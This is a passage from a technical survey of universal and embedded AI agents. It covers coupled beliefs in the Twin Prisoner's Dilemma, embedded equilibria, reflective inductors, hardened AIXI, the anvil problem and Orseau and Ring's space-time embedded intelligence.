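$$S(\lambda,w) = \log\frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

Its average over all universes is the mutual information between policy and environment, which is zero when beliefs are decoupled. Meulemans and colleagues consider two sources of similarity. Agents may have a common origin, as when a company runs many copies of one AI model or when organisms share genes. They may also arrive independently at the same solution to a similar task. The formula doesn't depend on the source, and a prior could also couple an agent to opponents unlike it.

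For example, suppose an agent is equally likely to be running the policy "always cooperate" or "always defect". It believes with probability 1/2 that the other agent is a copy of itself, and otherwise that the other's policy is independent of its own and equally likely to be either one. Each of the two universes with matching policies then has weight 0.375, and each of the two with different policies has weight 0.125. Decoupled beliefs would give all four a weight of 0.25. The degree of similarity is about 0.58 bits in a matching universe and −1 bit in the others, and its average under the agent's beliefs is about 0.19 bits.

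These numbers also limit how much the agent may have to learn, because the expected total prediction loss of a Bayesian mixture in universe $\lambda$ is at most $-\log w(\lambda)$. In a matching universe, this limit is about 1.4 bits with coupled beliefs and 2 bits with decoupled ones. If the policies differ, the limits are 3 bits and 2 bits, so believing in similarity raises the limit when the similarity is absent. Meulemans and colleagues point out that the limits may be loose, and that coupled and decoupled weights sometimes produce exactly the same mixture. They also prove that, averaged over all universes, the coupled predictor does at least as well as the decoupled one. But they average using the coupled prior, so the result depends on the agent's beliefs about similarity being right.

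### The Twin Prisoner's Dilemma

Coupled beliefs have their clearest effect in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. The agent's payoffs are:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent cooperates** | 2 | 0 |
| **The agent defects** | 3 | 1 |

Let $p_C$ be the probability that the other cooperates given that the agent does, and $p_D$ the probability that the other cooperates given that the agent defects. An agent that conditions on its action expects $2p_C$ from cooperating and $3p_D + (1-p_D) = 1 + 2p_D$ from defecting. It cooperates if

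$$p_C - p_D > \tfrac12.$$

An agent certain that it faces a copy of itself has $p_C = 1$ and $p_D = 0$, so it expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. If the agent instead thinks the other is equally likely to match its move whether it cooperates or defects, it expects more from cooperating only if the probability of a match is above 3/4.

The agent may also be unsure whether the other agent is a copy of it. Meulemans and colleagues consider an agent that assigns probability $\alpha$ to the other being a copy and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from the same prior. All the policies are deterministic. In a single round, $p_C - p_D$ equals $\alpha$, so the agent cooperates if $\alpha$ is above 1/2.

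When the agents play repeatedly, a much weaker initial belief can be enough. Suppose that both agents use this prior, break ties in the same way and care only about the current round. They really are copies, so they always make the same move. Two independent policies would match every time only by coincidence, and each match therefore makes the copy hypothesis more probable. Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy defects in each of the first $k$ rounds against an opponent that does the same. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the probability that the other is a copy is

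$$\alpha_k = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,m_k}.$$

The agents start to cooperate when this exceeds 1/2, which happens when $\alpha > m_k/(1+m_k)$.

The table uses $\alpha = 0.1$ and invented values of $m_k$. Under these values, 5% of policies, by weight, always defect against a defector, and in each round, policies with half of the remaining weight stop defecting.

| Earlier rounds of mutual defection | $m_k$ | Probability that the other is a copy | Expected gain from cooperating |
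|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.100 | −0.80 |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.175 | −0.65 |
| 2 | 0.288 | 0.279 | −0.44 |
| 3 | 0.169 | 0.397 | −0.21 |
| 4 | 0.109 | 0.504 | 0.01 |

The agents defect four times and cooperate from the fifth round on. With the same policies and an $\alpha$ below about 0.048, they would defect forever, because $m_k$ never falls below 0.05. Whether two identical agents cooperate can therefore depend entirely on their prior.

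### The causal objection to cooperating

A causal decision theorist would object that the agent's choice doesn't influence its twin's, because the two move at the same time. Defecting yields 3 instead of 2 if the twin cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the twin defects. An agent that intervenes on its action gives the twin the same probability $c$ of cooperating whether the agent itself cooperates or defects. It expects $2c$ from cooperating and $1 + 2c$ from defecting, so it defects however similar it believes the twin to be.

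Ortega's *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (2026) builds the causal treatment of actions into a universal agent. The agent has a Solomonoff mixture over programs that generate complete histories, but it treats its actions as "interventions, not evidence" and updates its beliefs only on the world's responses. It doesn't maximise reward, so it wouldn't defect for the causal theorist's reasons. But under its update rule, if it decided to cooperate, it would learn nothing about its twin until it saw the twin's move.

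Meulemans and colleagues reply that the causal calculation changes the agent's move while keeping the twin's fixed. If both run the same deterministic program on the same input, there is no possible universe in which one cooperates and the other defects, so the payoffs of 3 and 0 are impossible. They add that judging what would happen after a different choice always requires an assumption, and that the usual assumption of independent players is wrong for copies. Twins that condition on their actions also earn 2 each, compared with 1 each for twins that intervene.

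The causal theorist can accept all of this and still defect. Twins that intervene do badly because each faces an opponent that defects, and either would earn even less by cooperating alone. As in Newcomb's problem, the two sides disagree about whether to judge a decision by its effects or by how well agents that make it tend to do. Meulemans and colleagues give greater cooperation as one reason to condition, so the cooperation that follows doesn't independently support their choice.

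Their reply also requires the similarity to be real. Suppose an agent with $\alpha = 0.6$ plays repeatedly against a simple program that always cooperates. Both cooperate in the first round, and each further match strengthens the agent's false belief that it faces a copy of itself. It therefore continues to earn 2 per round when it could earn 3 by defecting, as an agent that intervened would. The first agent loses much less against a program that always defects. It loses one point in the first round, then rejects the copy hypothesis and defects from then on.

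### A decoupled agent that behaves identically

Meulemans and colleagues concede that a decoupled agent can behave exactly like an embedded one. The embedded best response depends only on the environment model $\rho(e \mid ha)$, so an ordinary AIXI-type agent with this environment as its only hypothesis would choose the same actions. The same is true of the one-step planner if the designer also supplies $\rho(a \mid h)$ as the only policy. It doesn't generally work to split every universe into its policy and environment and then update the environments on percepts alone, because this discards the evidence from the actions.

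They reply that the two agents have different beliefs. The decoupled agent is certain of its single, complicated environment, while the embedded agent is uncertain which of many universes it inhabits. This difference can affect behaviour if the agents use their uncertainty to explore. In Thompson sampling, for example, an agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its weight, and acts for a while as if it were true. The embedded agent would sample from many universes and the decoupled agent would always pick the same environment, so they would explore differently. Agents that simply maximise expected reward would behave the same, so for them the different beliefs only change how the behaviour is explained.

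In a version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Meulemans and colleagues give a decoupled agent a hypothesis under which the environment copies the agent's current move and presents it as the opponent's. If this hypothesis has prior weight $\alpha$, then in the long run the agent learns to cooperate under the same condition on $\alpha$ as the embedded agent. But it cooperates because it believes that its move causes the opponent's, which is false when both move at once.

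They argue that a large prior weight is easy to justify for a universe with two identical agents and harder to justify for an environment that copies the agent's moves. This argument is only partly convincing, because "return the agent's own move" is a very short program, and AIXI's prior also favours short programs. The universe with two identical agents has a clearer advantage in situations that the other agent hasn't faced yet. An agent that has learned that it accepts low offers can use this universe to predict that its copy will accept them too, even if nobody has made the copy an offer. It can't get this prediction from the environment that copies moves. The decoupled agent with the single environment $\rho(e \mid ha)$ does make the same prediction, but only because its designer derived that environment from the universes.

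### Equilibria between embedded agents

Mutual cooperation in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma is never a Nash equilibrium, because either player could gain by defecting alone. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define new equilibria for agents with coupled beliefs.

In an $\epsilon$-subjective embedded equilibrium, two conditions hold for every agent $i$:

- Its policy is an embedded best response to its own mixture universe $\rho^i$.
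- Its mixture universe is within $\epsilon$, in total variation distance, of the true distribution over its histories.

The agents may disagree about what would happen after moves that nobody makes. In the exact version, with $\epsilon = 0$, an agent that is certain that it will cooperate has no defined expectation of what follows if it defects. The definition therefore takes this expectation as a limit of beliefs that leave some doubt. For example, an agent might believe that both players cooperate with probability $1-\epsilon_r$ and that both defect with probability $\epsilon_r$, where $\epsilon_r$ shrinks to zero. However small $\epsilon_r$ becomes, the agent expects the other player to defect if it defects. Cooperation is therefore its best response, and what it sees confirms its belief that both players cooperate.

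The convergence theorem applies to infinitely repeated games in which all players see every move and know their own payoffs. If each agent follows its embedded best response and its beliefs have a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty, then for any $\epsilon > 0$ the agents eventually play an $\epsilon$-subjective embedded equilibrium with probability above $1-\epsilon$. If their beliefs are decoupled, they end up near a Nash equilibrium, consistent with Kalai and Lehrer's earlier theorem. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents reach, and in the example above mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both possible.

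An embedded equilibrium requires the agents to share a distribution $q$ over the universes that nature or a designer allows. Each agent judges actions that it takes with positive probability by their true consequences, and actions that it never takes by their consequences under $q$. The policies form an embedded equilibrium if each is a best response to these combined expectations and the true universe is one of those allowed.

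If all the agents in the repeated game start with the same mixture universe, their behaviour comes arbitrarily close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective one, but some subjective equilibria produce behaviour that no embedded equilibrium matches.

These definitions provide a precise way to write down an assumption about how players are related, which standard game theory leaves fixed. They don't settle the dispute with the causal theorist, because the choice of $q$ determines the answer. If a twin matches every change of move under $q$, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. If $q$ keeps the other player's policy fixed, the definition gives the Nash equilibria and the twins must defect.

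The results are weaker when agents see different things and have to learn their payoffs. Their private histories can then be correlated, as if a common source had sent each of them a related message before the rest of the game. Meulemans and colleagues prove convergence to a correlated version of the subjective equilibrium. But dogmatic beliefs can make any deterministic policy a best response here, so we can infer little about how well the agents do from the fact that they are in equilibrium.

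### Why a simplicity prior favours similar agents

So far, the agent's belief in similarity has been an arbitrary feature of its prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses produces this belief automatically, because a program for a universe with two identical agents has to describe the agent only once.

Suppose an agent's program takes 100 bits and running it in a second place takes 10 more. A universe with two copies of the agent then takes 110 bits, while one with two unrelated agents whose programs are the same length takes 200. Under the simplicity prior $2^{-K}$, the universe with copies has $2^{90}$ times as much weight. Its degree of functional similarity is about 90 bits, which grows with the length of the agent's program. If the agent then acts in a way that only its own program would predict, it also learns something about the other agent.

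Meulemans and colleagues prove that the Solomonoff prior is coupled and includes universes with arbitrarily high degrees of similarity, for any choice of programming language and encoding.

They also suggest that simplicity supports a large $\alpha$ in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, but this doesn't follow from the comparison of lengths. The factor of $2^{90}$ is the weight of a copy relative to one particular unrelated opponent. To judge whether it faces a copy, an agent has to compare that hypothesis with all unrelated opponents together. Their total weight, relative to the agent's own program, can be close to 1, while the copy's relative weight is $2^{-10}$, so the odds of a copy may start at only about 1 to 1,024. If "always defect" is a five-bit program, $m_k$ never falls below 1/32, and twins with those odds would defect forever.

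Complicated behaviour is much better evidence of similarity than simple behaviour. If two agents make the same hundred unusual choices in a row, coincidence is a very poor explanation, and the evidence quickly outweighs initial odds of 1 to 1,024 that they are copies. A simplicity prior therefore lets agents recognise each other from complex behaviour, but it may not make them cooperate in a game where a trivial program would make the same moves.

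### The reflective universal inductor

The convergence theorems require a class of universes that includes the ones containing the agents themselves. Reflective oracles provide such a class for embedded agents, as they do for Self-AIXI, but ordinary Solomonoff induction does not. Meulemans and colleagues also propose an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, a Solomonoff-style predictor whose hypotheses can query the predictor.

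Its hypotheses are programs $M$ that generate a history bit by bit and can query an oracle $\tau$. With prior weights $w_M$, they form the mixture

$$\rho_\tau = \sum_M w_M\,\lambda^\tau_M,$$

where $\lambda^\tau_M$ is the distribution over histories that $M$ produces with the oracle's help. A query asks whether $\rho_\tau$ gives a particular next bit a probability above $p$ after the history $h$. As with a reflective oracle, the answer must be correct unless the probability is exactly $p$, when it may be random. The definition is again circular, because the programs that make up the mixture use the oracle's answers.

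A contrarian program with weight 0.2 in the mixture shows how the oracle's answers can be consistent. The program queries the oracle about whether the mixture gives 1 a probability above 1/2 as the first bit, then outputs whichever bit is less probable according to the answer. If the other programs, with total weight 0.8, give 1 a probability of 0.9, the mixture's probability of 1 is at least 0.72 whatever the contrarian program outputs. The oracle therefore correctly returns yes, and the program outputs 0. If the other programs give 1 a probability of 0.5, an answer of yes makes the mixture's probability 0.4 and an answer of no makes it 0.6, so both answers are wrong. The oracle can instead choose its answer by a fair coin toss, which is consistent because it makes the probability exactly 0.5, where a random answer is permitted.

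Meulemans and colleagues prove that for every universal prior that a program can approximate from below, some oracle satisfies all these requirements at once. The resulting predictor dominates every universe in its class, so its predictions converge to the true probabilities in each of them. They don't know whether a given prior determines only one such oracle, and their definition doesn't require the oracle to be computable.

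The two kinds of oracle differ in several ways:

| | Reflective oracle | Oracle for the reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of a query | The output of any chosen program | The next bit that the mixture predicts |
| Probability lost when a program never answers | The oracle assigns it to possible outputs | It stays out of the mixture |
| Priors | Agents can have different priors | All agents share one prior |
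| Queries for each output bit | No limit | A limit that the program sets before its first query |
| Exact infinite-horizon planning | Possible | Not possible |

Meulemans and colleagues prefer the inductor's treatment of programs that never return an output, because it is closer to Solomonoff's original method. A reflective oracle may assign the probability lost to these programs in a way unrelated to simplicity, though its predictions can still converge. The inductor also resembles a trained sequence model more closely, since the agents use a single predictor of what comes next.

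An agent limited to a finite number of queries cannot calculate exact values, because even the one-step planner's values depend on an infinite future, but it can estimate them to any chosen accuracy. Meulemans and colleagues therefore use agents that look further ahead and calculate more accurately over time. A universe that combines such agents with an environment within the same limits belongs to the class, so the agents' beliefs have a grain of truth. If the planning horizon grows without limit and the error shrinks to zero, the agents converge to the correlated form of subjective equilibrium, with policies that are approximately best responses to their beliefs.

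## How far each design removes the line between agent and environment

Embedded Bayesian agents have beliefs about universes that contain them, but nothing in such a universe has to carry out their reasoning. A design can therefore remove the line between agent and environment in one respect and keep it in another. The table compares five designs on five questions. Self-reflective AIXI, Wyeth's proposal, combines joint beliefs, a reflective oracle and a one-step choice.

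| | AIXI | Self-AIXI | Joint AIXI | Self-reflective AIXI | Embedded Bayesian agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it give its own actions probabilities? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do its actions inform it about the world? | No | No, only about its policy | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its beliefs are coupled |
| Is its own policy among its hypotheses? | No | With a suitable oracle | Not in general | Yes | With a suitable oracle |
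| Can it represent the world altering its computation or its actions? | No | Only as a change in its behaviour | In its beliefs, but not in its plans | Yes, for later actions | One-step planner: yes, for later actions. Best response: not in its plans |
| Does the world limit its computation? | No | No | No | No | No |

Joint AIXI and the embedded best response predict their own actions but ignore those predictions when they plan, which explains the "not in its plans" entries in the fourth row.

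AIXI has no hypotheses about its own policy, but a similar gap appears when its environment contains another AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues point out that no program can approximate AIXI's choices from below. An environment containing a second AIXI is therefore outside the class of environments the first one considers, and the usual guarantee of accurate prediction doesn't apply.

All five designs have unlimited computing power. Wyeth notes that such an agent would never need a calculator or a scratchpad, and credits Abram Demski with convincing him that this is a serious gap. Wyeth and Hutter call unlimited computation the main limitation of AIXI with a reflective oracle, because it leaves unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself. An agent that already calculates exact values gains nothing from a faster processor. A practical approximation would benefit from one, but to predict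 how much, it would have to predict the choices of a better reasoner. It could more easily predict the effect of losing computing power.

### Is joint prediction the key step?

Catt and colleagues don't claim that Self-AIXI is embedded. They say that other researchers "go further and drop the dualism" of reinforcement learning for a more realistic picture in which the environment contains the agent. Meulemans and colleagues agree that Self-AIXI isn't embedded, and classify it as decoupled because it has a self-model but doesn't treat itself as part of its environment. They call predicting actions and percepts jointly "the key step we take towards embeddedness".

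Wyeth thinks Self-AIXI makes little sense as a theory of embedded agency, since Catt and colleagues designed it as a model of distillation. But he showed that with a reflective oracle, separate and joint beliefs differ by at most a constant factor, so he calls the difference "epistemic but not ontological". The difference matters mainly before the agent has much evidence and for actions it never takes.

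Planning also restores part of the separation between agent and environment that joint prediction removes. A universe has no function that takes an action and returns a percept, so Meulemans and colleagues have to extract one from the mixture before they can define a best response. The agent then plans with a model that takes its own action as an input.

Demski and Garrabrant ask for more than either design provides. In their account of embedded agency, the agent has no such function to optimise. Its models of the world must fit inside the world, and it must reason about itself as a physical system whose parts can change and work against one another. A mixture over all computable universes does not fit inside any of them. Even an exact forecast of the agent's actions does not show which of its parts will produce them or whether those parts agree.

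Wyeth considers this a very demanding standard. He thinks a rigorous theory that met it would amount to a theory of how to design a superintelligent machine, leaving only the problem of aligning its goals. He therefore sets limited computation aside and studies problems that would remain even with unlimited computation. One is that the world can affect an agent through side channels, which are physical influences that bypass its official inputs and outputs.

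### When the world changes the agent's actions

Wyeth takes an example from Samuel Alexander, in which a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site. In some rooms, radiation can flip bits in the robot's computer and make it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into such a room, each time planning to behave properly.

Suppose a robot earns 0.5 for staying outside a room, 1 for a right move inside it and 0 for a wrong move. Radiation in the room turns a right move into a wrong one 60% of the time, and the history records the move the robot actually makes. AIXI learns that right moves earn 1 and plans to make one. It therefore values going in at 1 and goes in every time, but earns 0.4 on average, less than it would earn by staying outside.

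Self-AIXI learns from the same record that it makes the right move in that room only 40% of the time, so it values going in at 0.4 and stays outside. Self-reflective AIXI and the one-step planner of Meulemans and colleagues would do the same. Joint AIXI and the embedded best response have the same forecast in their beliefs, but they would go in because they plan to make the right move. The choice in this example depends on whether the agent predicts its later actions or plans them, not on whether its beliefs are separate or joint.

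Wyeth describes two kinds of corruption that self-reflective AIXI handles well. In a noisy situation, the hardware has a small, uniform chance of replacing the chosen action with another, and the agent still picks the best action once it has learned the odds. In an out-of-control situation, the choice has no effect, so no choice is worse than another.

If the hardware instead always swaps two actions, an agent that wants the first will select it, but the second will happen. Wyeth accepts this because he thinks a decision theory should identify the action the agent wants to happen. An engineer would still have to find and undo the swap.

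Hardened AIXI, which Wyeth devised with Hutter, can learn to undo it. This agent ignores the record of its past actions. At every step it works out which actions AIXI would have chosen, given the percepts it has received, and acts as if it had taken those:

$$\pi_{\text{hard}}(h_{<t}) = \pi_{\text{AIXI}}(a^*_1e_1\ldots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1}), \qquad a^*_k = \pi_{\text{AIXI}}(a^*_1e_1\ldots a^*_{k-1}e_{k-1})$$

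In the radiation example, hardened AIXI remembers choosing the right move every time but receiving the reward only 40% of the time. It concludes that right moves are unreliable in that room and stays outside. After two actions are swapped, it learns that choosing the second has the effects of the first.

The agent in effect treats its faulty hardware as part of the environment. Let $f$ be the rule by which the hardware changes actions, and let $f\circ\pi$ be the behaviour that results when an agent with policy $\pi$ runs on this hardware. Let $\mu_f$ be an environment that receives the intended action, changes it according to $f$ and then responds as $\mu$ would. Then

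$$V^{f\circ\pi_{\text{hard}}}_\mu = V^{\pi_{\text{AIXI}}}_{\mu_f}.$$

Hardened AIXI on faulty hardware therefore earns exactly what ordinary AIXI earns on perfect hardware in the environment $\mu_f$. If AIXI's class contains $\mu_f$, AIXI's guarantees also apply to hardened AIXI, even though it does not predict its own actions.

Computation can have physical side effects too. Wyeth discusses a game devised by Nate Soares, in which an agent can take one prize from a box or crack the box open and take all ten. Cracking it requires a very long calculation, and all the prizes are destroyed if a thermometer detects too much heat from the agent. Soares argues that AIXI couldn't represent the possibility that computing for longer would heat it up. Wyeth replies that if an approximation of AIXI controls which calculations it runs, it would learn their effects as it would for any other action. If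 it lacks that control, he thinks the game is unfair to it, although it could still learn to predict the heat. He would rather study a version in which overheating makes the agent take actions it didn't intend, which is the same problem as the radiation.

### The anvil problem

Critics of AIXI have suggested that a robot controlled by it might eventually drop an anvil on its own head to see what would happen. They question whether such an agent could learn that destroying its hardware would end its rewards.

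AIXI can represent part of this danger because its class includes environments in which percepts stop, or rewards fall to zero, once the anvil lands. If the anvil would smash the robot's camera and reward device, an ordinary physical model of the scene predicts the loss of percepts and rewards.

The case is harder when the computer stands in its own rack and the anvil would hit only that rack. A physical model then predicts that the camera and the reward device will keep working. AIXI assumes it will keep choosing good actions, so it may predict no loss of reward from crushing the rack. Its class also contains environments in which its actions have no effect after the anvil falls, but it needs some reason to favor one of them.

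The agent can't learn the reason from direct experience, because it can make this mistake only once. Engineers might teach it the reason by disturbing the computer briefly and harmlessly while the agent is still learning. Ordinary AIXI would learn little from this, because it would treat the bad actions in its history like any other past actions. Similarly, a player who takes over a game from a clumsy friend learns nothing about the rules from the friend's mistakes.

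Hardened AIXI would notice that its intended actions don't have their usual effects whenever someone interferes with the circuits in the rack. If it also knows some physics, a simple explanation is that the rack transmits its choices to the world. Crushing the rack would then permanently cut the connection, so the agent has a reason to protect it. It can conclude this without representing that the computer in the rack produces its choices.

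The agent would still believe that it controls its actions in the situations where it does, rather than conclude from the same evidence that physics settles everything and its choices never matter. When nobody interferes, the hypothesis that intended actions happen predicts each action with certainty, while a physical model of the computer will usually be less exact. If the physical model gives each action a probability of 0.9, then after 50 actions the odds have moved by a factor of nearly 200 in favour of the simpler hypothesis that intended actions happen.

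This argument is informal. It assumes a very good approximation of AIXI, a prior that favours the physical explanation, and engineers who finish training the robot before it can drop an anvil on itself.

Self-AIXI could also learn from the engineers' interference, since its self-model would learn to predict bad actions after a disturbance. But because it keeps separate beliefs about its environment and its own policy, it has more difficulty learning from what happens to other machines. If it watches anvils crush a hundred other computers, its environment mixture will assign a probability close to one that anvils stop computers. These percepts don't change its policy weights, so they don't shift weight from a policy that continues to act well after an anvil falls on its own rack to one that stops. A large policy class also contains programs that read the history and stop only if other computers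 did. Self-AIXI can use these to predict that an anvil would stop it too, but only to the extent that its prior already favours them.

An agent with joint beliefs can give weight to universes in which one physical law governs its own computer and all the others. The same hundred observations then count directly as evidence about what it will do after the anvil falls. A simplicity prior favors these universes because one law for all computers takes fewer bits to describe than a law with an exception for the agent. This is a stronger argument for joint beliefs than the radiation example, but it applies only to agents that use their forecasts, such as self-reflective AIXI and the one-step planner. Joint AIXI would learn the same law and still assume that it would act well afterwards.

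Belief in an immaterial mind needn't be fatal. People who believed in immaterial souls mostly took care of their bodies, but they also felt pain, and people who can't feel pain often injure themselves seriously. A designer can give a robot a substitute for pain by connecting damage sensors to its rewards. AIXI would then learn to avoid whatever tends to precede low reward, without needing to know which objects make up its body. This would protect it best against harms that resemble milder ones it has already survived.

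### Missing probability as death

AIXI's beliefs already contain a quantity that can represent death. The environments in its class may give the possible next percepts a total probability of less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies:

$$L_\nu(h_{<t}a_t) = 1-\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

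A policy chooses an action only after a history that ends in a percept, so if no percept arrives, the agent never acts again. The probability of this death at each step is the amount by which the environment's percept probabilities sum to less than one. For any sequence of death probabilities, some environment has exactly those shortfalls.

Martin and colleagues prove that for an agent that maximises value, this kind of death is equivalent to entering a state that it can never leave and in which every reward is zero. They show that, as a result, an agent that knows its true environment will try to avoid death if rewards lie between 0 and 1, but will seek it if they lie between −1 and 0.

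Suppose an agent can either go on living with a reward of 0.5 at every step or press a button that ends its life. Living is worth 0.5 and dying is worth 0, so it doesn't press the button. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes living worth −0.5 while dying is still worth 0, so the agent presses it. Adding a constant to all rewards normally has no effect on what an agent chooses. It does here because the agent receives no percept after death, and so no reward to which the constant could be added. The answer to the anvil problem therefore also depends on the reward scale. An agent with negative rewards might drop the anvil because it understood perfectly what the anvil would do.

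Martin and colleagues also show that AIXI becomes more confident of its survival the longer it lives, whatever the true risk. Suppose an agent considers two environments equally likely, a safe one and one that has a 1% chance of killing it at each step. Each step it survives slightly lowers the probability it assigns to the dangerous environment. After 500 steps, it is more than 99% sure that it is in the safe environment. An agent in the dangerous environment has only about a 0.7% chance of surviving that long, but if it does, it is just as confident.

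AIXI's growing confidence that it will survive covers only the actions it takes. It may still believe that some other action would probably kill it. Martin and colleagues write that AIXI "learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". An agent that has always avoided anvils may therefore remain afraid of them, but the fear has to come from its prior or from what it has observed elsewhere.

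Under this interpretation, an agent with joint AIXI's prediction failure would keep expecting to die for no good reason, because its predictor keeps assigning probability to the history ending. Normalising the predictor removes this false expectation, but the agent can then no longer represent real danger as missing probability. A reflective oracle has a similar effect because it assigns the missing probability to ordinary outputs. Agents that use one can represent death only as a lasting state without reward. The reflective universal inductor leaves the missing probability out of its mixture, so it could still represent death as an end to the history.

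A joint distribution can also represent the agent's computer failing to produce its next action, by losing probability at the point where that action should appear. AIXI's environments can't represent this failure because they take actions as given. Suppose an agent believes there is a 10% chance, before each later action, that its computer will stop for good. With a reward of 1 at every step and $\gamma = 0.9$, a one-step planner values the future at about 0.53. Joint AIXI values it at 1, because its planning formula supplies every later action and so ignores the chance that the computer will stop.

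### Space-time embedded intelligence

In all of these designs, something outside the environment calculates the agent's choice. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) gives a definition without that external machine. It starts from AIXI and from bounded optimality, Stuart Russell's proposal to look for the best program that a given computer can run in the available time. AIXI and bounded optimality both keep the agent separate from its environment, so the environment can't damage or destroy the agent.

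Orseau and Ring first move the agent's program and memory into the environment. At each step, the agent proposes its next program, and the environment determines which program it actually gets. The agent can in principle predict that engineers will upgrade it, but an outside device with unlimited computing power still runs its code. This change already rules out some familiar kinds of optimality. For any agent, some environment always gives a reward of 0 to that agent's code and 1 to any other, so no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run.

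They then let the environment run the program as well. Here $\pi_t$ stands for the full contents of the agent's memory at step $t$, including its code, and $\rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})$ is the probability that the world turns the earlier contents into $\pi_t$. A utility function $u$ scores the sequence of contents between 0 and 1, and the weights $\gamma_t$ discount the future. The best agent is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\big(\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big)$$

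The set $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ contains every initial program of at most $\tilde l$ bits. Orseau and Ring describe $\tilde l$ as the number of bits the programmers are willing to write. This limit applies only to the initial program, which may later grow or shrink as the environment allows. The formula needs no separate limit on computing time, because the environment determines how much computation the agent gets.

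Their example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The agent begins as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a pattern inside it, its "heart", remains intact. Small patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. Suppose one initial program keeps the heart intact with probability 0.99 at each step and another with probability 0.9. If the weights fall by 10% per step and add up to 1, the values of the two programs are about 0.91 and 0.47, so the definition selects the first.

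AIXI and Self-AIXI maximise over actions, whereas Orseau and Ring's formula maximises only once, over initial programs, and includes no further choice after the world starts running. They say that only the processes that define the initial program, such as the programmers, make genuine choices, and that the programmers are themselves part of the environment.

The definition therefore ranks agents but gives them no rule for choosing actions. If the winning program compares actions or predicts its own behaviour, it does so because such programs do well in this world. Orseau and Ring present this as a way to avoid the problem of self-reference. An embedded agent changes its environment by calculating, so when it works out the consequences of its actions, it has to account for the calculation too. Their framework scores each program by what happens when the world runs it, and leaves the program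 to handle self-reference as far as doing so improves its score. The problems of conditioning on an unlikely action don't arise in the definition, but they may return inside any program that reasons about what it should do.

Orseau and Ring's framework also doesn't give programmers a practical way to choose an initial program. With a limit of 1,000 bits, there are about $10^{301}$ initial programs, and comparing them requires knowing $\rho$. Orseau and Ring suggest using a universal prior adjusted to include everything that people know about the world, but admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ". They also concede that for narrow tasks their framework may be a step back from Russell's, because it hides the exchange of actions and observations that makes an agent's behaviour easy to reason about.

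The agent's boundary also becomes unclear, because after the first step the heart may drift away from its original cells, and the utility function may depend on the whole grid. Orseau and Ring welcome this, since it lets them ask formally where an agent ends and what it means for one to die. Wyeth and Hutter accept that the framework seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but because it assumes so little, they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence.
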